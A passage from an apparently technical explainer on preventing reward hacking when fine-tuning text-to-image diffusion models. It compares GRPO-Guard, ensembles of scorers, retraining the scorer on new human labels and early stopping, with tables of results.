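| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

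The rewards nearly match, so slower optimisation doesn't explain the difference in quality. Human evaluators who compared 100 pairs of images also preferred GRPO-Guard on GenEval and text rendering. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, GRPO-Guard's learning rate was a third of the baseline's, which may have prevented some damage by itself.

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* also reports that GRPO-Guard with a KL penalty does better than Flow-GRPO with the same penalty. The repair needs no extra scorer or human data, so there is little reason not to use it alongside the other safeguards. But it doesn't detect scorer errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't eliminate hacking caused by the reward model itself, and on GenEval, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium still lost 11% of its quality.

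### Ensembles and retraining

An ensemble needs several scorers with different weaknesses, and each must score every training image. Taking the minimum of their scores gives better protection than averaging when one scorer badly overrates an image. If three scorers give an exploit 3, 0 and −1, the average is 0.67 and the minimum is −1. However, the minimum can also suppress an unusual good image that only one scorer underrates.

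BRAID's bootstrap results support using the minimum score from several similar scorers. Hong and colleagues found that combining rewards that measure different things only partly prevented hacking. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on a weighted sum of the text reward and GARDO's two auxiliary scorers raised the text reward much more slowly than GARDO did.

Retraining the scorer on the tuned model's images is the most direct remedy, because it adds data from the region the search has reached. This requires new human judgements after each round of optimisation, but people can find exploits with fewer judgements because optimisation makes exploits more common. In the three-image example, a random sample of 50 images from the prior has only a 0.5% chance of containing an exploit. After tilting with $\beta=0.4$, exploits make up 8% of the output, and a random sample of 50 has a 98%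 chance of containing one.

Experimental support for image models is still indirect. *HPSv3++* and ArtifactReward both used new human labels to address scorers' blind spots, but neither tested repeated rounds of collecting human labels on a tuned model's images, updating the scorer on those labels and continuing optimisation. Such a test would also have to check whether each correction leads the model to a new exploit.

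### Early stopping

Early stopping is the simplest safeguard, but it needs a measure that falls when the images get worse. Uehara and colleagues' baseline shows how quickly images can get worse. The table gives the average true score for 400 images at successive checkpoints, based on the aesthetic predictor and LLaVA's check for the requested object.

| Checkpoint | Average true score | Images without the requested object |
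|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.79 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 389 |

This model had a KL penalty throughout, but it didn't prevent the collapse. The aesthetic predictor's scores alone would not have shown the problem in time, because at checkpoint 3 the 350 images that passed LLaVA's check averaged 7.41, higher than any earlier average. The stopping signal therefore has to measure something the reward leaves out, in this case whether the right animal is in the picture.

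*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that early stopping avoids the collapse but leaves its causes in place. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* warns that early stopping can end training before the model has learned all it could. Both objections are fair, but a developer who saves checkpoints can use early stopping with any of these methods, with little extra work beyond checking the images.
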